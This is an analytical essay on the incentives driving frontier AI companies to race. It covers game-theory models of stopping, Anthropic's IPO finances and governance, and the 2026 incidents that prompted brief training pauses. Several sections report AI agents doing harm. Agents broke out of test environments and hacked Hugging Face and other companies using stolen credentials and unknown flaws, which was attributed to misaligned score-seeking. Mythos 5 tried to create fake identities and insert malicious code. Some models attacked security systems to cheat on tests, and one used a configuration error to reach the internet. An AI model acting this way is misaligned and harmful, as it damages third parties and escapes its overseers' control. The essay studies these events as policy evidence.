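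In practice, if companies published after a delay, each would have a head start for that long, and part of the contest would return. They would also keep some research private, which would give them the same reason to hurry as before. Foreign rivals could use whatever was public. Gan also treats the danger as AI systems escaping control, which leaves out people who would use published methods to do harm. Gan's account is useful for explaining why secrecy speeds up a race, but it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

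### When rivals stop where a monopolist would

In Gan's model, companies always reach the end of the takeoff period and choose only how fast to get there. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that advance at the same fixed speed and choose when to stop for good. A company that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, although a rival that continues may take some of its customers. The danger comes only from development, depends on the more advanced company, and ends when both have stopped.

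Suppose a company with no active rival earns *π* a year and the interest rate is *r*. Stopping now is worth *π*/*r*. If the company keeps improving its technology for a short time *dt*, it earns *π* *dt*, which exactly offsets the interest it loses by waiting. The better technology also raises all its future profits by a proportion *g* *dt*, but there is a chance *λ* *dt* of losing them in a disaster. The net gain is (*π*/*r*)(*g* − *λ*)*dt*, so the company should continue while *g* is greater than *λ* and stop when the two are equal.

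For example, suppose that a company's profit grows by 10 percent for each year it develops its own technology, however advanced its rival is, and that the annual hazard of disaster is 2 percent times the number of years since development began. A monopolist stops at year 5, when the hazard equals the gain. By then, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22 percent. Two rivals who see each other perfectly make the same comparison and also stop at year 5, so all of the 22 percent danger would remain without rivalry.

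Rivalry can still push companies too far for their own good, even when they go no further than a monopolist would. Suppose each year of a rival's progress reduces a company's profit by 4 percent. When both companies advance together, each one's profit grows by only 6 percent a year. They would do best to agree to stop at year 3, when the chance of disaster is about 9 percent. Instead, each continues until year 5 because it ignores the profit it takes from the other, much as Gan's companies do in the contest.

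Rivalry takes companies past the monopolist's stopping point when better technology also wins them a larger share of the market. If pulling a year ahead of a level rival raises a company's share from 50 to 55 percent, with the same hazard and the same 10 percent growth, then moving ahead raises its profit by about 20 percent a year. That gain equals the hazard at year 10. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is the latest the companies can stop if they observe each other perfectly. The earliest they can stop is about year 7, when a company would stop if its rival had never got past the starting point. The chance of disaster is about 39 percent by year 7 and 63 percent by year 10.

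Neither company goes past year 10 because each can predict that if it stopped then, the other would stop immediately. At that point, even taking customers from a rival that has stopped would no longer justify the danger, and both companies prefer stopping together to going on. Before year 10, a company may be willing to continue after its rival stops, so the first to stop can lose customers while the danger continues.

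These figures assume that the danger ends when development does. If it lasted as long as the technology existed, stopping would not remove the danger the companies had already created. Fudenberg and Koh show that each company would then weigh the extra profit against the increase in danger rather than the total.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A company can't follow a rival's example until it knows the rival has stopped. Meanwhile, the company that stopped loses customers and still faces the danger from the other's research. Fudenberg and Koh study this delay in a simpler version of their model where the hazard is constant and high enough that both companies would gain by stopping together.

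Suppose the hazard is 12 percent a year and interest is 10 percent. A year of a company's own progress still raises its profit by 10 percent, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 4 percent. If both companies stop now, each expects to receive the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each expects 6.25 years' worth. If one company stops but its rival never finds out and keeps racing, the company that stopped expects 3.8 years' worth.

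The value of stopping first therefore depends on how quickly the rival finds out. If the rival takes a year on average to find out and then stops too, stopping first is worth 8.7 years of profit. If it takes ten years on average, stopping first is worth 5.6 years of profit, which is less than racing is worth. With these numbers, a race in which neither side ever stops can persist if the average delay is more than six years, and such a race is certain to end in disaster.

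Faster news only partly solves the problem, because stopping second is still better than stopping first. With an average delay of one year, a company that stops first can expect 8.7 years of profit, while a company whose rival has already stopped can expect 9.8 by continuing until it learns of the stop. Each may therefore keep going for a while, hoping the other stops first. With a delay of one month, the advantage of stopping second shrinks to about 0.1 years of profit. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, how far the companies go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information is, on average, roughly proportional to the delay.

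Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each company thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will continue whatever happens. The table uses the same numbers as before.

| Average delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What two reasonable companies do |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 5 years | Both race forever |
| 1 year | They race forever with a probability of at most about 10% |

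Shortening the delay from ten years to five makes things worse. If a company expects a reasonable rival to stop today, stopping too is worth 8.46 years of profit on average. Continuing until it has proof that the rival stopped is worth 8.38 years with a ten-year delay and 8.59 with a five-year delay, because the proof would arrive sooner. With a five-year delay, both companies therefore wait for proof that never comes. With a one-year delay, a reasonable rival would follow so soon that stopping first is worth the risk of facing a rival that never stops.

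The numbers in these examples are invented, and real delays are probably much shorter than five years. The reasoning still shows that better monitoring may not help companies that distrust each other. The stubborn rival need not be irrational in the ordinary sense, since a company that thinks the danger is tiny would behave the same way, as would a government determined to lead whatever the consequences.

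In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down, pause and start again, which is closer to what AI executives have proposed. Safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster can happen only when the most advanced company is ahead of safety. If the danger of getting ahead is low, the companies always race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects. If it is high, they may still race for a time, but racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint is harder if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

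### Evidence that would separate the explanations

When a race is very dangerous, Gan attributes most of the danger to rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows that once the danger is high enough, all the companies would prefer to stop, and they may fail to do so only because none trusts the others to follow. The findings differ partly because of what companies can do in each model. In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival that speeds up. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if companies could respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies can respond to each other but can't choose their speed.

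The most useful evidence would be how companies respond when a rival verifiably stops for a long time. If the contest is the main obstacle to stopping, they should continue, perhaps more slowly, like the companies in Gan's model, which cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. If the obstacle is coordination, they should stop too. A short pause would be much weaker evidence, because rivals would expect it to end. The answer may also change over time, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the same company ignores a rival's stop while the danger is low but follows it later.

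Better monitoring would provide another test. If companies slowed down once they could check on each other, without any penalty for those that didn't, mistrust or poor information had probably kept them racing. If they could see everything their rivals were doing and still raced, the value of winning would be a better explanation.

Economists could also estimate the value of a lead directly instead of fitting it to an assumed speed. They could measure how many customers a company gains when its model is the best available, and how many it keeps after a rival catches up. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive reduces the research share from 50 to 8 percent. If leads are worth little, the contest can't explain much of the pace, unless companies expect much more from the final prize than from today's market.

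Companies' private estimates of the danger matter just as much. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, their own impatience and the harm they ignore could account for the speed Gan assumed. If they put it at 50 percent and race anyway, strong pressure from rivals is much more likely. If a company pulled far ahead of all its rivals and then slowed down, that would suggest rivalry had been driving it. If it kept going just as fast, the reward or a low estimate of the danger would be the more likely cause.

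## What do AI companies, their investors and their staff stand to gain or lose?

The most detailed account of a frontier developer's rewards is the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It sets out Anthropic's accounts, its large contracts and the risks it sees. According to Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, OpenAI filed a draft prospectus in June but kept it confidential, so most figures about OpenAI come from executives or leaks.

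Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025, in each case less than half the figure Amodei gave at Davos. He was probably quoting annualised revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. For a company growing this fast, that number is much higher than actual sales for the year.

US rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus but not of the quarterly ones.

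| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion in 2025 (audited); $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (company-stated) | $50 billion a year, annualised (leaked, October 2026) |
| Operating result | Loss of $8.1 billion in 2025 (audited); loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (company-stated) | Loss of $74 billion in 2028 (forecast reported in late 2025) |
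| Valuation | $1.8 trillion after the first day's trading (market price) | $1.25 trillion (reported target for a funding round) |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion (company-stated) | $1.4 trillion (press report, late 2025) |

Anthropic's 2026 revenue and commitments come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's revenue and both companies' valuations come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, which relays what unnamed sources told Reuters. OpenAI's revenue is quite uncertain, because Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) had given a much higher figure in September, also from unnamed sources. OpenAI's forecast loss and commitments come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* and may be out of date.

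Investors are paying for future growth. In June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) calculated that it would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Its revenue over the 12 months to September was $35 billion. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so buyers were counting on revenue growing at least tenfold in about four years.

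### What a new model earns

Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of a draft. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

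That percentage measures how quickly customers move to the newest model, not how much Anthropic would lose by releasing one later. If every developer slowed down, many customers would keep buying the models they already use.

Anthropic's growth after it fell behind is a better clue to the value of a lead. Its quarterly sales growth dropped from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 percent in the third. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the drop to a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's and others', though he notes that some people attribute it to seasonal effects. Growth of 145 percent a quarter couldn't have lasted anyway. Even so, Anthropic's sales rose by nearly half while its models looked weaker, which suggests that the runner-up in this market still gains something.

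A company that stopped improving would be in much more trouble. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Models that anyone can download trail the best models that companies charge for by about four months on average. With prices falling this fast, the company's existing technology would not earn much for long, so stopping while its rivals continued would cost it more than Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* implies.

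AI that does AI research could make speed even more valuable. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic warns that using AI to accelerate its research may advance capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. It also tells investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints".

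Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers believe, because companies list every risk they can think of to guard against shareholder lawsuits. Still, Anthropic described its risks in 93 pages, while SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### How compute bills turn a reward into a pressure

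Frontier developers sign contracts for computing power years before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic has promised to pay $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. TechCentral.ie gives a total of $417 billion because it leaves out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. At that rate, the bills due over the next 12 months would take all of the year's revenue. The company is in no danger of running out of money soon, because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly another $100 billion in November. But based on figures in *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and the bills after the first year average $117 billion a year.

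Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

Fixed bills make it more expensive for a developer to delay a model for further tests. In an example with invented numbers, a developer will have sales of 80 this year if it releases a model on time, or 60 if it spends some months on further tests. If it rents computing power as needed, at 70 percent of sales, it earns 24 by releasing on time and 18 by waiting, so the delay costs 6. If it has already signed computing contracts for 56, it still earns 24 by releasing on time but only 4 by waiting, so the delay costs 20. If it also has to pay salaries of 10, waiting means it must borrow or sell shares to get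 through the year.

Renting computing power at short notice would avoid this pressure, but it is expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it had to buy on short terms, at much higher prices than under long contracts. A growing company therefore has a good reason to sign long contracts early, and those commitments then encourage it to keep growing.

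Fixed contracts can also help safety research, because a company that has paid for idle chips can run tests on them at little extra cost. But there seem to be few idle chips. Anthropic says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. It also says that in a sample week in July, 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. In Gan's model, safety research got 5 percent of all computing power, including the part that serves customers. Measured that way, Anthropic's share may have been lower than 5 percent.

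The contracts also give other companies a stake in Anthropic's growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports agreements under which Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, about $3.1 billion a month. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, supply the company and resell its models. If Anthropic slowed down, they could lose as shareholders, suppliers and resellers, although Google might gain some of the customers for its own AI models.

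### Staff shares and the cost of quitting

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. These usually vest over several years, often four, so employees earn the right to keep a few more each month or quarter. Anyone who leaves early gives up any shares that haven't vested.

Suppose an engineer receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and considers quitting after one. If the share price hasn't changed, quitting means giving up $1.5 million in unvested shares. If the price has risen tenfold, it means giving up $15 million. Anthropic's value has risen on this scale. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put it at $61 billion in mid-2025, and the price Anthropic set for its shares 16 months later put it at about $1.5 trillion.

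Vesting doesn't reward speed directly, since shares vest on schedule whether the next model is early or late. But it makes leaving expensive and ties an employee's wealth to a company whose value depends on rapid growth. Going public doesn't end that dependence immediately. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most of the rest is subject to a lock-up, a ban on sales that lasts up to 180 days.

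NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that month before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. His warning is more believable because he gave up money when he made it. His resignation is weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. Some may disagree with him about the danger, some may think they can do more good inside the company, and some may agree with him but not want to lose their shares.

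The lock-up will end by May 2027, and what staff do then may help to distinguish these explanations. If many leave and criticise the company, money had probably been keeping some of them there. If they leave without criticising it, they may just be rich enough to stop working.

### Who could make Anthropic slow down

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry. The seven founders hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on normal matters, however many shares the public buys. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its managers must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

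However, this purpose doesn't determine how fast Anthropic should move. A director who thinks humanity will be safer if the company stays ahead can satisfy the duty by racing. The purpose also legally protects directors who want to slow down at the expense of profit, but it doesn't require them to.

The special share protects the founders from other investors, but their own financial interest could still influence them. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares brought them about $1.9 billion.

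The Trust has less power than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. Employees vote on such matters with a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who give shares away gain less personally from a high share price, but they may still want it to rise because the charity would benefit. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

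OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. An earlier form of that control failed in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the staff, who also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares.

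These arrangements leave the companies' contracts for computing power in place. If either company ran short of cash, its lenders and suppliers could pressure it even without voting rights.

### Motives other than money

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else he could work on. Someone who believes this sees every month of delay as harmful to patients, apart from any lost revenue.

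Anthropic's founders also believed that they would be more careful than OpenAI, the company they left. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) reports that they thought leading on safety required building advanced models as well as studying them. Every company can believe that it is the safest, though at most one can be right. The founders' worry about one developer led them to start another, and WGCU now describes the two as neck-and-neck competitors.

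The effect of status is harder to document, because executives rarely admit to wanting it. Scientists may value building the best AI model much as inventors valued the agricultural society's medals. Big Technology reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's growing size will help him influence the industry's direction. A company needs to stay near the front to have that influence, so wanting it is a reason to keep up, much as profit is.

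One way to tell these motives from the desire for money is to look at cases where they conflict. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

### The race to the top

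Amodei argues that competition can also make the whole industry safer, which he calls a race to the top. A company that develops a safety technique can publish it for others to copy. Responsible practices attract talented recruits, so rivals adopt the practices to compete for the same people. Published analyses of risk help the public oversee every company. He stresses that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

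Amodei's main example is recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence on other companies' practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's lead pushes rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He also points out, and Amodei concedes, that a company can set an example from second place.

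The trade-off is worthwhile if the safety gained from better practices outweighs the danger added by the extra speed, but nobody has measured either effect. If better practices cut the danger at every company by 20 percent, a 25 percent increase from the extra speed would cancel the benefit.

The recruiting example is plausible but weak evidence. Amodei reports it himself, he names no particular practice, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the companies they turned down a false idea of what recruits want. That would not matter much if the practice were a good one, since a rival that copied it by mistake would still be safer. Competition for recruits also encourages only practices that recruits can see and understand, so it gives a company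 no reason to spend another month looking for a fault that outsiders would never hear about.

### Do customers and investors pay for safety?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei saying that businesses want AI models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety. The number of Anthropic customers who spent at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. But Claude was also popular for writing software, and sales figures can't show which quality customers were paying for.

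Customers respond to price. Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to different AI models, found that freely downloadable models processed 13 percent of the text it handled in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, so many customers will pay extra, but these figures don't show whether they do so for safety, reliability or better results. A study that offered buyers equally capable models with different safety records would give much better evidence of whether they will pay for safety.

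Investors' behaviour gives a slightly better test, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown in September 2026. Shareholders discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in mid-August, and prospective buyers were still considering up to $2 trillion in early October. The estimates fell to $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion later that month, after Anthropic briefed the prospective buyers on its finances. Investors apparently cared far more about slower sales than about Amodei's wish for slower research. But they may not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

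Anthropic says the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Indian Express. One reason may be that customers and governments don't always distinguish between companies. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. A careful company would then suffer for a rival's mistake, which makes its own precautions less profitable and gives it another reason to want rules that apply to every company.

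The stock market is even less likely to price in the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors who fear such a disaster can't escape it by selling their shares, so their fear has little effect on the share price. Share prices therefore provide almost no warning of a disaster on that scale, although they can fall over an accident that would ruin a single company.

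## What have AI companies done when rivals advanced or danger appeared?

Companies' actions are better evidence of their motives than executives' statements, because slowing down costs money. If rivalry sets the pace, we would expect companies to weaken their safety promises when competitors catch up, and no company to slow down alone. If the reward matters most, each company should release a model as soon as customers will pay for it, however far behind its nearest rival is. If the danger restrains companies, an accident should slow their work even when rivals carry on.

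The predictions overlap because even a company that cared only about profit might pause after an accident, which can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. So it matters what a company stopped, when, and how much it gave up.

### Safety promises with a clause about rivals

Anthropic trained the first version of its AI model, Claude, in spring 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not sell it, because it was wary of speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Microsoft and Google announced chatbots of their own in February 2023, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March. Anthropic explained that month in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

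Anthropic had held Claude back alone until a rival released ChatGPT. Rivalry is the obvious reason it stopped waiting, since each further month gave competitors more of a new market. But a company that cared only about the danger might have made the same choice, because waiting had also become less useful. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, keeping Claude off the market could do little to ease the race among AI companies, much as restraint by one competitor alone makes nobody safer in Polborn's model.

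OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company needs before it develops or releases a dangerous model. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

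Anthropic committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it promises to delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only the precautions its lead allows. Anthropic's clause would not require a company level with its rivals to wait, although competitive pressure is probably strongest between evenly matched rivals. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, the clause would seldom require a long delay.

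The clauses are strong evidence that both companies expected competition to limit their caution, but weaker evidence of what either would do under pressure, because a company can be more careful than it has promised. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the pressure themselves by stalling regulation for years, and that all of them "succumb to the incentives".

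A dispute from the same weeks shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so at least some consumers seem to have liked Anthropic's refusal.

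### The attack on Hugging Face

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. That week, OpenAI instead argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that can use software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

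OpenAI later brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood attributed their behavior to misaligned score-seeking and did not find a longer-term scheme. The agents had learned to get a high score in ways their developers never intended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then secured the jobs and restarted them one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while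 smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of the models, which it estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It says the stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The same framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to a rival.

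OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported a test in which models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

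Rivalry alone doesn't explain this slowdown. In June, OpenAI wanted governments to decide, yet by August it had slowed its own work without waiting for a law or for a competitor to announce a pause. The main change in between was an accident, followed by signs that the next model was more dangerous. But the slowdown was short. OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, about a month after first saying the model might reach that rating. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and sold the rest, so the reward still mattered.

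### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic first said that it already had the safety guardrails to prevent the kind of behaviour that may require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that article, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents that it reported in late July. If the pause had already lasted several weeks by the end of August, it was probably under way when Anthropic suggested that it didn't need one.

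In one of the incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reports.

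Both companies moved people as well as pausing training. Nolan reports that Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers to security in April, before the July incidents became public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These transfers are better evidence of caution than a promise, because engineers working on security can't improve products at the same time. Some of the security work also protects the companies' own property.

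More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement described at the start. Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed it, as did Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan quotes an influential AI commentator who suggested that the pauses were the statement's first success. This is hard to judge because the wave of accidents had prompted the statement, and OpenAI says it stopped some work immediately after the attack. If OpenAI's account is right, the statement can't have caused the first pause, though it may have made the pauses easier to announce.

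### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own.

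He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute campaigned for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that current models show such behaviour, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for each company to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law might forbid such an agreement. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. A company in a race would have good reason to open itself to evaluators on its own but leave limits on speed to a joint agreement, because giving evaluators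 access would hurt it much less than falling behind.

Sam Altman rejected the call for a pause in 2023. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, Altman told staff that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other companies, though some might not agree. In his public reply to the debate on 14 September, he said that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be, he said, and no competitive pressure in America could justify recklessness. He wanted government help mainly with international coordination, and said companies should first do what they could themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also welcomed a "deliberate pace", according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar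 segurança* (2026).

OpenAI soon had to act on Altman's words when, around 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before restarting on 1 October.

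News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous Astra model its most aligned to date. That model had a perfect score in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, but this evidently did not establish that its successor would be safe to release.

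OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a strong counterexample to the idea that revenue alone determines whether companies release models. OpenAI could earn money from the finished model only by letting customers use it, and the company was spending heavily and competing closely with Anthropic. But a company interested only in profit might also have shelved the model if it feared that another break-in would cost more than several months of sales.

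### Google, Meta and xAI

Other companies had accidents too. In May, during a test of its hacking skills, Google's Gemini broke into three companies. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to KTVU. Google disclosed the attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse had hacked another company because of a mistake in how a test was set up.

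Google kept releasing models during the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them 12 days before Anthropic announced its next delay. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta sped up in August, but a headline alone is weak evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta employees signed the letter on pacing, while Nolan's list of the signatories' employers does not include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

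Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore did not visibly spread to Google. Even in a coordination game, Google would have had little to follow, because the pauses were partial, lasted only a few weeks, and might have become known to it only after they ended. Google may also have considered its own accident less serious. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down after trouble with their own models, which suggests that a company responds more strongly to an accident that people blame it for than to the same danger at a competitor.

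### Six weeks and fourteen days

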